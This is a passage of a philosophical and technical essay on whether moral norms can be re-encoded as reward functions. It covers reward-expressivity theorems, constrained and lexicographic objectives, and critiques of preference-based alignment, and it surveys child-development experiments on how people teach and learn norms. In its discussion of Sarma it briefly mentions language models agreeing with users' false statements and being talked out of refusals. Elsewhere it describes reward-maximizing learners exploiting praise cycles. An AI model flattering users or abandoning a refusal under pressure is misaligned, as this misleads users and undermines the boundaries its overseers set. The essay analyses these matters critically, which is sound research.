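A ranking can match a rule perfectly when every outcome is certain and still fail to settle what to do under risk. Ranking every trip with a crossing below every trip without one doesn't determine whether a 5% chance of a crossing is acceptable. For that, the theorist needs to say how much worse a crossing is, and putting a number on it again makes it possible for a large enough benefit to outweigh the rule. The philosopher Seth Lazar turns theories with rules into rankings so that he can use decision theory to extend their verdicts to uncertain cases. Schroeder warns that this problem may not arise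 for some theories. If Kant's duties concern the principle someone acts on, an act can't have a 50% chance of fulfilling a duty, because the agent either acts on the right principle or doesn't.

| Re-encoding | Same verdicts in the given cases? | Same behaviour when payoffs or probabilities change? | Same account of why the act is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank outcomes by everyone's lies | Not if a lie prevents more lies | No | Only if lying is wrong because it adds to the number of lies |
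| Rank one's own present lies below everything else | Yes | Yes for payoffs; unsettled for risk | Disputed: Portmore's side thinks so, Hurley doesn't |
| Describe the outcome as "taking the last apple" | Yes | Yes, for baskets of any size | Yes, if rudeness is the reason for the description |
| Give 1 to whatever the agent would do | Yes | Yes, but only by copying each new choice | No |
| Give violations a low prior probability | Often | No: the agent may seek out rare violations | No |
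| Give violations a prior of zero | Yes | Yes, unless every option risks a violation | No |

The apple example works best because its description includes the reason for the rule. It helps show that a learner of outcomes can follow a norm, but it is less useful for showing that we can do without norms, since Broome's test uses a norm to choose the description.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

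Many engineers who try to make AI systems act on human values treat those values as preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach *preferentist* and criticize it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Its proponents assume that people roughly maximize a utility or reward function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that a well-designed system satisfies the preferences of its user or of people in general. In one common method, engineers ask people to compare a model's answers, fit a reward function to those comparisons, and train the model to score highly on that function.

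The most common model of such choices gives each option $c$ a probability that depends on its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose it is 1, the road is worth 4 to the cost-counting courier and the shortcut is worth 2.5. The model then predicts that this courier takes the shortcut on about 18% of days. That might be reasonable for someone who compares the two routes and sometimes makes a mistake. But the rule-keeping courier never considers the shortcut, and no finite penalty makes its probability exactly zero. The model can therefore represent an option that someone has ruled out only as one that they find very unattractive.

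Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. People may have no common scale for comparing those values. They can also make the same choices for different reasons, like the two couriers with identical records. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a sadist's preferences can be as consistent as anyone else's.

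They add that engineers often confuse what people prefer with what people find acceptable when combining many people's answers. Someone may find a rude reply funnier and prefer it overall, but still think it is unacceptable from an assistant. An engineer who asks only which reply is better won't learn that the person finds the rude one unacceptable.

A preferentist can answer that these are complaints about poor data. With comparisons at enough different rates of pay, a richer utility function could distinguish the two couriers. This is probably true for predicting what they do, but it doesn't help with the sadist, because more data would only describe the sadist's preferences more accurately.

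Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They offer this as a research agenda, and the standards could still be re-encoded as a reward. An engineer could ask people whether each reply meets the agreed standard, record the answers as 1 or 0, and use those numbers as the reward when training a model. But people would have to agree on the standard before anyone could record the numbers.

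## What theorems about reward functions prove

An engineer who turns an agreed standard into rewards assumes that rewards can express it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave this assumption its best-known form in 2004. His *reward hypothesis* is that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single kind of reward (discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). If the hypothesis is true, every norm that someone wants an agent to follow has a matching reward function, and the re-encoding objection succeeds at least for behaviour. Computer scientists have since proved that some norms have no matching reward function, and have worked out fairly exactly which ones.

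### A rule that fits no reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who sets a task for a learner, Bob, by listing the policies she finds acceptable. This task is close to a pure norm of acceptability, because it divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable without grading them further. Alice must then find a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. Her reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the same total on average and every other policy earns less.

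Abel and colleagues prove that for some lists no Markov reward does this. One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Two states are enough to see the problem. Suppose the courier drives round a circuit with two junctions, A and B, and can turn left or right at each. Either turn leads on to the other junction. The rule is to turn the same way at both. Write $a_L$ and $a_R$ for the rewards for turning left and right at A, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ for the rewards at B:

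| Turn at A | Turn at B | Reward per circuit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $a_L + b_L$ | Yes |
| Right | Right | $a_R + b_R$ | Yes |
| Left | Right | $a_L + b_R$ | No |
| Right | Left | $a_R + b_L$ | No |

The two acceptable policies together earn $a_L + b_L + a_R + b_R$. The two unacceptable ones together earn the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies the rewards at each junction by a constant, so the two sums stay equal. This happens because a Markov reward is assigned to each turn separately, while the rule is about the combination of turns.

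A looser standard would let the acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Rewards still can't express the same-direction rule under this standard, but they can express "don't turn right at both junctions". If left turns earn 1 and right turns earn 0, the permitted policies earn 2, 1 and 1 per circuit and the forbidden one earns 0. However, a courier who maximizes this reward will always turn left twice, although the rule permits three policies. Someone also has to specify that the cutoff for acceptability lies between 0 and 1. A permission can be harder to express than a ranking, because if the three permitted policies all earn the same, the forbidden one must earn the same too.

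These failures also occur in cases that weren't designed to produce them. Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But the lists were random, not norms that people hold, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real norms have this problem.

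It matters that the lists can contain more than one policy, because a suitable reward always exists when the task is to follow one particular policy that never randomizes (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*). A designer who already knows the right action in every state can reward exactly that action, much as the trivial function awards 1 for whatever the agent would do.

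Even then, the reward can't determine what the agent would do in states it never enters. Abel and colleagues give an example of two policies that earn the same reward because they differ only in an unreachable state. Suppose one courier has resolved never to cross a locked courtyard, and another would cross it if the gate were open. They earn identical rewards as long as the gate stays shut. Bowling and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since both policies lead to the same histories. But Gibbard's idea of a norm as a plan covers situations that never arise, and the difference between the couriers would matter if someone opened the gate.

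### Giving the courier a memory

The same-direction rule has a matching reward if the courier remembers the last turn. A state is then something like "at junction B, having last turned left". A designer can award 1 for each turn that repeats the previous one and 0 for any other turn. Over ten turns, always turning left or always turning right earns 9, and every other sequence earns less. According to Bowling and colleagues, follow-up work by Abel and others resolves the example by constructing a new state in a similar way.

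Those who think norms reduce to rewards could cite this example as a reduction, and their opponents could cite it as a case where someone merely wrote the norm in by hand.

The last turn is an ordinary fact that anyone can record, and the reward is short, needs no exceptions and still works if the city adds a third junction. It therefore passes the tests of verdicts and behaviour, much as "taking the last apple" did. But the designer chose to record the last turn, rather than the weather or the time of day, because the rule was about turns, and the reward doesn't explain why turning the same way matters. A reductionist can fairly answer that designers write every reward by hand, including the reward for delivering a parcel. The example shows that a reward can express the norm, but not that the courier could have found the norm in a record of what follows each turn.

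### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues replace the list of examples with a general answer. They start from preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). They prove that a Markov reward matches someone's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

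| Condition | What it requires | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A courier who can't compare an owner's rights with a patient's need for insulin, and isn't indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Broome's Maurice, if both ways of staying at home are the same outcome |
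| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better | A courier with a quota of crossings |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y, and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | A courier who won't risk a crossing for any pay |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | A courier who must repeat the last turn |

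If preferences meet the first four conditions, a reward already exists, provided that it can depend on the whole history. After each step, the designer pays the agent the amount by which that step changed the value of the history so far. In general this takes a complete memory of everything that has happened, which no real agent has. Temporal indifference removes the need for it. The value $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

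$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. An earlier step can make later differences matter less, but it can't reverse them. The same-direction rule needs exactly such a reversal, because left is the better turn at B after a left at A and the worse one after a right.

A strict prohibition violates continuity. Suppose a courier prefers an uneventful trip by the shortcut (X) to a trip by the road (Y), and prefers the road to a crossing (Z). Continuity requires some chance of a crossing at which the shortcut is as good as the road. For the courier who loses 25 per crossing, that chance is 24%, since 10 − 0.24 × 25 = 4. With a penalty of 1,000 it is 0.6%, and with a penalty of a million it is 0.0006%. The chance shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. For a courier who refuses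 any risk of a crossing, the shortcut is better than the road at a chance of zero and worse at every chance above zero, so there is no break-even point.

Defenders of continuity can doubt that anyone is this strict. A courier who would never agree to cross private ground for money may still cycle along its edge, where a gust of wind could push the bicycle over the line. This is a good objection to many supposedly absolute rules. It suggests that the courier's real rule forbids routes with a serious chance of crossing. A designer can penalize choosing such a route, but somebody has to decide what chance counts as serious.

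### A quota of crossings

Suppose the landowners accept crossings on at most 10% of the courier's trips. As before, the shortcut gives a reward of 10 with a 30% risk of a crossing, and the road gives a reward of 4. If the courier takes the shortcut on one trip in three, crossings occur on 10% of trips and the average reward is 6 ($\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 4$), the highest any policy can achieve within the limit.

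A designer who wants to get this behaviour from a single reward might look for the right penalty per crossing:

| Penalty per crossing | Value of the shortcut | Value of the road | What maximizes reward | Trips with a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.3 | 4 | Always the shortcut | 30% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture at all | Anywhere from 0% to 30% |
| 21 | 3.7 | 4 | Always the road | 0% |

A penalty of 20 makes the one-in-three policy optimal, but also every other mixture, including the one that breaks the quota at every opportunity. With any other penalty, the optimal policy is to take the same route on every trip. The penalty that produces a tie also depends on how often shortcut trips involve crossings. If that rate falls to 20%, the quota, still 10%, allows the shortcut every other trip, and the penalty that produces a tie rises to 30.

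In problems of this kind, called *constrained* Markov decision processes, the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* why no fixed penalty solves these problems in general. With a single reward, there is always an optimal policy that never randomizes, but under a constraint every such policy may be worse than one that randomizes.

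Szepesvári also describes getting round the difficulty by continually adjusting the penalty. The algorithm raises it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. In a simple simulation, the agent settled on the right mixture when the penalty changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging from one extreme to the other when the policy changed faster. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce the courier's behaviour, but the penalty no longer measures how bad a crossing is. The algorithm adjusts it to hold the agent to the 10% limit, which someone has to supply.

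The quota violates independence. Road trips alone are acceptable and shortcut trips alone are not, so the road is better. But the preference reverses when each option is mixed with road trips in the proportion of one to two. The road mixed with the road is still the road and earns 4, while the shortcut mixed with the road meets the quota and earns 6. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity. A critic could take this as a reason to distrust quotas, because whether today's crossing is acceptable depends on how many blameless trips surround it, and those trips may not matter much to the owner whose ground the courier crosses today.

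Several rewards with limits can express more norms than one reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that they can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as no policy randomizes and no acceptable policy produces exactly the same pattern of visits and actions as an unacceptable one. For the same-direction rule, suppose the courier gets one point for a left at A and one for a right at B. The acceptable policies then score 1 per circuit, and the unacceptable ones score 0 or 2. A lower and an upper limit together can require a score of 1, whereas a single reward can only push the score up or down.

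The restriction to policies that never randomize matters because a courier who tosses a coin at every junction also scores 1 per circuit on average, and so stays within both limits while breaking the rule half the time. Limits on averages can't distinguish this courier from one who tosses a coin once and then keeps to the same direction.

### When every route carries a risk

An infinite penalty is the obvious way to express a strict prohibition, but it works only if at least one route never involves a crossing. Suppose floods sometimes force couriers off the road, so that 1% of road trips involve a crossing. The road is worth 4 − 0.01 × ∞ and the shortcut 10 − 0.3 × ∞. Both are minus infinity, so the courier has no reason to prefer the road, even though the shortcut is thirty times as likely to lead to a crossing. A penalty of 1,000 ranks the routes correctly, at −6 and −290, but a large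 enough reward would again make a crossing worthwhile.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) solves this problem with *lexicographic* rewards. Each route gets two numbers, the chance of a crossing and the expected pay. The courier takes the route with the lower chance of a crossing, and chooses the higher expected pay only when the chances are equal. The road (1%, 4) therefore beats the shortcut (30%, 10), and would still beat it if the shortcut paid a million.

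The proof builds on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences meet the other expected-utility conditions but not continuity, a list of numbers compared in order of priority, or lexicographically, can represent them. Shakerinava and colleagues add an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one, and show that two numbers are then enough. Independence still holds, so under mild assumptions lexicographic problems, unlike constrained ones, always have a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting point.

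The drawback of a lexicographic objective is a kind of fanaticism. The lexicographic courier prefers a route with a 1% risk and a pay of 4 to one with a 1.001% risk and a pay of a million. Two risks are rarely exactly equal in practice, so the pay would rarely matter. If staying home carries no risk of a crossing, the courier will stop delivering parcels altogether. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the goals can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

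The rule-keeping courier sorts routes into open and closed, while the lexicographic courier grades all of them on two scales, how often they lead to crossings and their average payoff. Both scales are outcome statistics. The failure of a single reward therefore shows that a norm can require something other than adding outcome statistics up, but it doesn't by itself show that a norm goes beyond them. The decision to put crossings before pay, however, is not itself a statistic.

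### One norm in many environments

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about combining goals. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does so too. Setting priorities among rewards, putting limits on them, or maximizing the lowest score therefore has no single-reward equivalent, apart from degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. This standard is demanding because the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy.

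They also draw attention to *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back. For any one environment, a designer who knows the map can penalize every place from which the agent can't return. But unless the instruction makes no real difference, no single reward expresses it in every environment, because a change such as a new one-way street alters which places should be penalized.

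This is close to Berker's point that what is required depends on what else the agent could do. It also makes the test of changed circumstances harder to pass. Abel and colleagues prove something similar for lists of acceptable policies. Such a list may have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reductionist can correctly reply that a reward may take the map as an input. The designer then has to state the instruction in terms of possibilities. A record of what happened doesn't contain those directly, though a learner with a good model of the streets could work them out.

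These theorems show limits on the goals that reward functions can express, but they do not show that the tasks are unlearnable. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic, constrained and some modal tasks.

### What a reward of 7 means

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) draws on these theorems to compare a reward function to a sentence, which has a form and a meaning. On this view, rewards are a notation for a preference between policies, and a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If someone tripled all the cost-counting courier's values and added 5 to each, the road would be worth 17 and the shortcut 12.5, but the courier would make the same choices.

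Different reward functions can express the same goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself each day she beats the previous day's time. She would collect the most rewards by alternating between slow days and fast ones. If she also penalizes herself equally for running slower than the day before, the gains and losses cancel, and the daily rewards no longer distort the original goal.

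This helps the anti-reductive side, since writing a norm as a reward only restates it in another notation and doesn't replace it with something more basic. It also helps the reductive side, because if a norm has no content beyond a preference between policies, the restatement loses nothing. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference. Whether that covers norms depends on the test of explanation, since a preference doesn't include the reason for it.

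### Needs that have limits

Biology may offer a case of standards that are not quantities to maximize. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that an animal's drives work as minimal criteria. An animal needs its temperature, acidity and salt levels to stay within survivable bounds, not to be as high as possible. The difficulty, they say, comes from the form of the drives rather than from having many of them, because a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" faces a constrained problem, like the courier with a quota, and its preferences can violate independence.

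This argument holds for budgets that limit an average risk, but it is less convincing for lethal limits. An animal that dies collects no further rewards, so an ordinary reward maximizer has a strong reason to stay within those limits. Discomfort that rises steeply near a limit would produce much the same behaviour. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different prediction errors for different features. That counts against a single reward signal in the brain, although separate signals could still be combined when the animal chooses.

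They argue separately against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. But completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences, so the lack of a ranking between two species doesn't show that either a grasshopper or a person has goals that can't be compared.

### Whether optimization excludes norms

Sarma (2026) goes much further than any of the theorems, arguing in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems trained by optimization can't respond to norms at all, however large or capable they become. Sarma's main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the comparison-based method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize.

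According to Sarma, an agent that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as constraints that no benefit can outweigh, which Sarma calls *incommensurability*. It must also be able to stop when it detects a threat to such a boundary, and not merely because stopping has the highest expected value. Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When the instruments give conflicting readings, the autopilot keeps optimizing, while the pilot suspends the process because continuing is impermissible.

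The argument that trained systems fail both requirements goes roughly as follows:

1. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to improve a score, needs that score to be a single number.
2. Developers must therefore put accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else on one scale.
3. Anything on one scale can be traded. If accuracy is worth 100, the system will give it up for 101 units of user satisfaction.
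4. The finished system always produces the highest-scoring output, so it can change course but never truly stop.

Sarma sees the results in two familiar faults: models agree with users' false statements, and users can talk them out of refusals. In Sarma's view, users who talk a model out of a refusal are changing the situation until complying scores higher than refusing, rather than breaking through a boundary.

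The weakest step is from a claim about the scale used in training to a claim about the system that training produces. Suppose an engineer tests a thousand route-choosing programs. On every test trip, the shortcut pays between 5 and 15 and carries either no risk of a crossing or a 30% risk. The engineer scores each program by its pay minus 100 per crossing and keeps the highest scorers. One program she keeps calculates expected pay minus 100 per expected crossing. Another discards every route that risks a crossing and takes the best-paid route that remains. Both choose the same routes in every test, so their scores are equal. Then the shortcut starts to pay 50 with a 30% risk. The first program calculates a value of 20 and takes it, while the second still rejects it. The engineer selected both programs with a single number, but only the first weighs crossings against pay.

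Sarma accepts this kind of reasoning for people. Sarma agrees that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them maximize it, and that the brain mechanisms it produced can override a reward. But Sarma argues that AI systems differ because optimization determines every step of their operation, whereas it only shaped the human brain. However, developers normally use the reward function during training, and a finished language model answers without computing it. The model computes probabilities for the next word from fixed weights. Choosing the most probable word maximizes probability, not expected reward, and the most probable continuation can be a refusal.

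The mathematics also conflicts with Sarma's claim that a lexicographic order has a hidden exchange rate, which shows at the point where the system stops pursuing the first goal and turns to the second. The order that Shakerinava and colleagues describe has no such point, because the second goal only breaks ties and no amount of it makes up for the smallest loss in the first. Sarma could reply that gradient descent needs a single number at each step, but that doesn't imply a fixed exchange rate. In the constrained algorithm that Szepesvári describes, the penalty changes from step to step to hold a fixed limit.

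Sarma could also reply that the program that discards risky routes only follows a rule, whereas norms extend to cases nobody has listed. Sarma regards a filter that blocks certain outputs as management from outside, and says the same of GRACE, a 2026 proposal by Jahn and colleagues that separates normative reasoning from the part of a system that optimizes. A one-line rule is not an understanding of property, but the impossibility argument depended on the single scale. Without that step, experiments have to settle how well a trained system handles new cases.

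Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity for norms but never that it has it. A machine's failures therefore count as evidence against the capacity, while its successes are dismissed as imitation, and it is hard to see what experiment would satisfy Sarma. But when a person gives in to pressure, Sarma says that the person has the capacity and didn't use it. This may be the right description of people, but Sarma needs an independent reason for applying it only to them.

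Sarma's more modest claim is better supported. Training a model to refuse by penalizing bad answers doesn't guarantee a firm boundary, and if the model stops refusing under enough pressure, it probably never had a firm boundary.

### From the training score to the trained system

A single training score therefore neither implies nor rules out that the trained system weighs everything on one scale. A network might learn to estimate something like total reward and choose accordingly, and Sarma's description would then fit it well. It might instead learn a rule, a set of habits, or a mixture that has no good name. The score can't distinguish these cases, because any two systems that behave alike during training get the same score.

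Language models give every possible next word a probability above zero, so strictly speaking they never rule anything out. That doesn't settle whether they can hold a firm rule, because a person with a firm rule may also have some small chance of breaking it by accident. A slip differs from a trade in that its chance doesn't rise with the reward. If a courier takes a forbidden shortcut on one trip in 10,000 however much it pays, the violations look like lapses. If the courier takes it more often each time the pay goes up, the courier is trading the rule for money.

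Researchers can measure this difference by offering a trained system a larger reward than any it encountered in training, and by changing only how often violations occur. They can also give learners identical rewards and vary only what the learners are told is acceptable. The same method works on people, who are easier to ask about their rewards and norms.

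## Experiments on how people learn norms and choose under them

A parent who gives a two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet may mean it as a reward or as a message about what to do. The child may take it as a reward and learn that the toilet is a good place to get sweets, or take it as a message and learn that the toilet is the right place to go. Either way, the child will use the toilet as long as the sweets keep coming, so the child's behaviour during that time won't reveal which of the two they learned.

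### Praise that a reward-maximizer would exploit

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found a way to distinguish rewards and punishments used as reinforcement from those used as communication. They asked people to train a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in one corner and had to reach a house in the opposite corner in four steps, without entering the garden. After each step, the teacher responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

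Suppose a teacher praises a dog for every step towards the house, ignores steps back, and gives it treats for going in. The dog walks home if it takes praise to mean "that was the right step". But if it maximizes its rewards, it paces at the door and never goes in. Going in earns 1 and ends the session, whereas stepping back earns 0 and stepping forward again earns 0.5, and the dog can repeat this forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, endless pacing is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.4.

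Computer scientists call this a *positive reward cycle*. The teacher can remove it by punishing each step back by more than 0.26, so an ordinary scolding would be enough. People need to watch for such cycles and remove them only if they think of praise as a reward to accumulate rather than as a message.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online responded to 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and 36 of them created at least one cycle. One six-step circuit through the garden earned the dog 1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). The numbers on the scale don't seem to explain the cycles, because 35 of the 39 also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four lots of praise than nothing at all. In a repeat with 80 people, cycles were about equally common whether the scale offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits (36 of 40 people),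 or only scolding and praise (35 of 40).

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, the first report of the original experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one teacher whose responses suited a reward-maximizing learner. The others mostly fell into two groups. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. This second group seems to have been teaching the dog where it was allowed to walk, which is close to a norm of acceptability.

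Later experiments let the learners respond. In each of three experiments, 180 people each taught one of six programs. Four of the programs maximized reward, and two treated each response from the teacher as evidence about which step was correct. In the first experiment, people taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they couldn't get the reward-maximizers to finish the walk reliably. Those programs moved back and forth to collect praise, and their teachers didn't cut the praise to stop them. A simulated teacher that used rewards purely as incentives could train all six programs, so the task was feasible.

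Teachers adjust somewhat. After a dog walked the path perfectly for seven days in a row, the average reward for the six-step circuit fell to 0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still praised its individual steps, however.

These experiments tested how people give praise and blame, with programs as the learners. There is less evidence about how people respond to praise and blame. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one, but this only shows what people expect of learners. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that real learners do interpret praise as a message. Their example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only for the praise, she should stop once he is no longer there to praise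 her. Children often keep up such habits, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial.

Even if they are right, a learner can read praise as a message without having a norm. The daughter might learn from her father's praise that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships. She would then still be learning about outcomes, with her father as a well-informed adviser. To get a norm from his praise, she must take it to mean that sharing is correct and also want to do what is correct. Ho and colleagues build that desire into their model of the learner, so the experiments don't explain where it comes from.

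### A rule from a single act

Three-year-olds will correct other people for breaking rules that nobody has stated. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 of them. In one task, an adult pushed a small block across a board with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter. A puppet then got the block into the gutter by tilting the board. The researchers recorded whether the child objected.

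Half of the children saw an adult who seemed to recognize the objects and know what one does with them, while the other half saw an adult who seemed to make the action up on the spot. Twenty-nine of 32 children protested at least once in the first case and 17 of 32 in the second. The difference in average protest was large (partial η² = 0.21, meaning the adult's manner accounted for about a fifth of the variation not due to other factors). It made no difference whether the adult was teaching the child or apparently working alone at another table.

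Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, then removed nearly every hint of a rule. In their second experiment, the adult took rubbish out of a bin bag, laughed at it, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. Some children saw the adult do this by accident ("Oops!"). Each child in either study had four chances to protest:

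| Study | What the adult did | Children | Average number of protests, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Acted as if the action were familiar | 32 | 2.47 |
| 2011 | Seemed to invent the action | 32 | 1.13 |
| 2016, tools | Acted on purpose, for the child | 16 | 1.56 |
| 2016, tools | Acted on purpose, for herself | 16 | 1.13 |
| 2016, tools | Acted by accident | 16 | 0.38 |
| 2016, rubbish | Acted on purpose, for the child | 16 | 0.94 |
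| 2016, rubbish | Acted on purpose, for herself | 16 | 0.81 |
| 2016, rubbish | Acted by accident | 16 | 0.19 |

The contrast between deliberate and accidental acts was of medium size in both 2016 experiments (r = 0.33).

A learner that tracked only outcomes would have had no reason to object to the puppet's method, which moved the shell about as well as the adult's and, like the adult's, brought no one a reward. Frequency doesn't explain the results either, because every child had seen the adult's action exactly once, whether or not it was an accident.

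A reductionist can answer that accidents are poor evidence of what people usually do, so a child who wanted only to predict behaviour would also learn more from a deliberate act than from an accidental one. That explains why the children treated the two acts differently, but not why they corrected the puppet. If they had only been predicting what it would do, the sensible response to a wrong prediction would have been to revise the prediction, but they tried to change the puppet's behaviour instead.

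Some of these protests may not have been about norms, however. Schmidt and colleagues counted remarks with words such as "must" or "wrong", but also plain instructions ("Push it with this one!"), silent demonstrations, and telling tales to the adult. A child could say "Not like this!" out of mere preference. The tendency to protest is real but modest. The children protested in fewer than a quarter of the trials with rubbish, even though they had practised correcting the puppet in a warm-up. The tendency does extend beyond copying adults. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) find that children protest when newcomers break rules that the children made up themselves, regardless of how much they collaborated on them.

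### Inferring a rule from its violations

Children also have to work out how far a rule extends. A rule against crossing private ground might forbid only crossing it, or it might also forbid letting others cross, such as by leaving a gate open. Most everyday rules are the narrower kind, called *act-based*, which forbid producing a result but not allowing it. Some psychologists suspect that people are born expecting this. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), argue that people could learn it by ordinary statistical inference.

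Their explanation rests on the *size principle*, according to which data that fit both a smaller hypothesis and a larger one containing it favour the smaller. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die has a 1 in 6 chance of producing each number that came up, against 1 in 10 for a ten-sided die. The six-sided die is therefore $(10/6)^{12}$, or about 460, times as likely to be the one in use.

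The same arithmetic applies to rules. Suppose half of all violations of the broader rule would be cases of letting someone else cross. If a child hears ten scoldings, all for crossing, the evidence favours the narrow rule by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, because under the broader rule at least one scolding would probably have been for letting someone else cross.

In the experiments, participants saw examples of people who broke an unfamiliar rule by causing some outcome, and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, participants applied the rule to other acts that caused that sort of outcome, but not to failures to prevent it. The examples brought the participants no gains or losses, so a learner that tracks only the results of its own actions would have learned nothing from them.

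People showed this pattern after just one example, which the size principle alone doesn't easily explain, since on the assumptions above a single scolding favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have also learned an *overhypothesis*, a more general expectation that rules tend to be act-based. They found that people who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read the next rule that way too. This shows that experience can shift the expectation, but not that experience created it, because evidence can also shift an inborn expectation.

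The learning is statistical throughout, which seems to support reduction, but the statistics are counts of violations, and somebody has to classify an act as a violation before a learner can count it. If nearly every courier in a town crossed private ground and got told off for it, a learner of the kind Nichols describes would infer that crossing is forbidden, even though couriers normally cross. Nichols's work therefore shows how a learner can use statistics to find out which norm holds, but it leaves open what it is for a norm to hold.

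A reductionist can reply that scoldings, like the dispatcher's marks, are outcomes too, and that the child may have learned only that crossing gets you scolded. That would give the child no reason to stay off private ground when nobody is there to scold. Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that representing a rule is enough to give people some motivation to follow it, because they are built to follow rules in general. If he is right, the motivation is separate from the count of scoldings. The experiments on the scope of rules don't test this further claim.

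Nichols uses similar reasoning to explain permission. People tend to assume that whatever nobody has prohibited is allowed, and they could learn this if their teachers normally mention only what is forbidden. A reinforcement learner has no counterpart to this inference. It has only an initial estimate of value for an action it has never tried.

The account works less well for broad rules. May points out that people often wrong each other by omission, as when they don't repay debts, answer emails or apologize. Learners can infer rules against these omissions if they see enough examples, but then a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as fully as narrow ones.

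### Which options come to mind

The most doubtful step in the case for a separate standard was the claim that people set some options aside before comparing the rest. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman provide the best-known evidence for it in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017). They described everyday situations and asked participants whether various events were possible, requiring some to answer quickly and others to reflect first. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral or irrational acts impossible.

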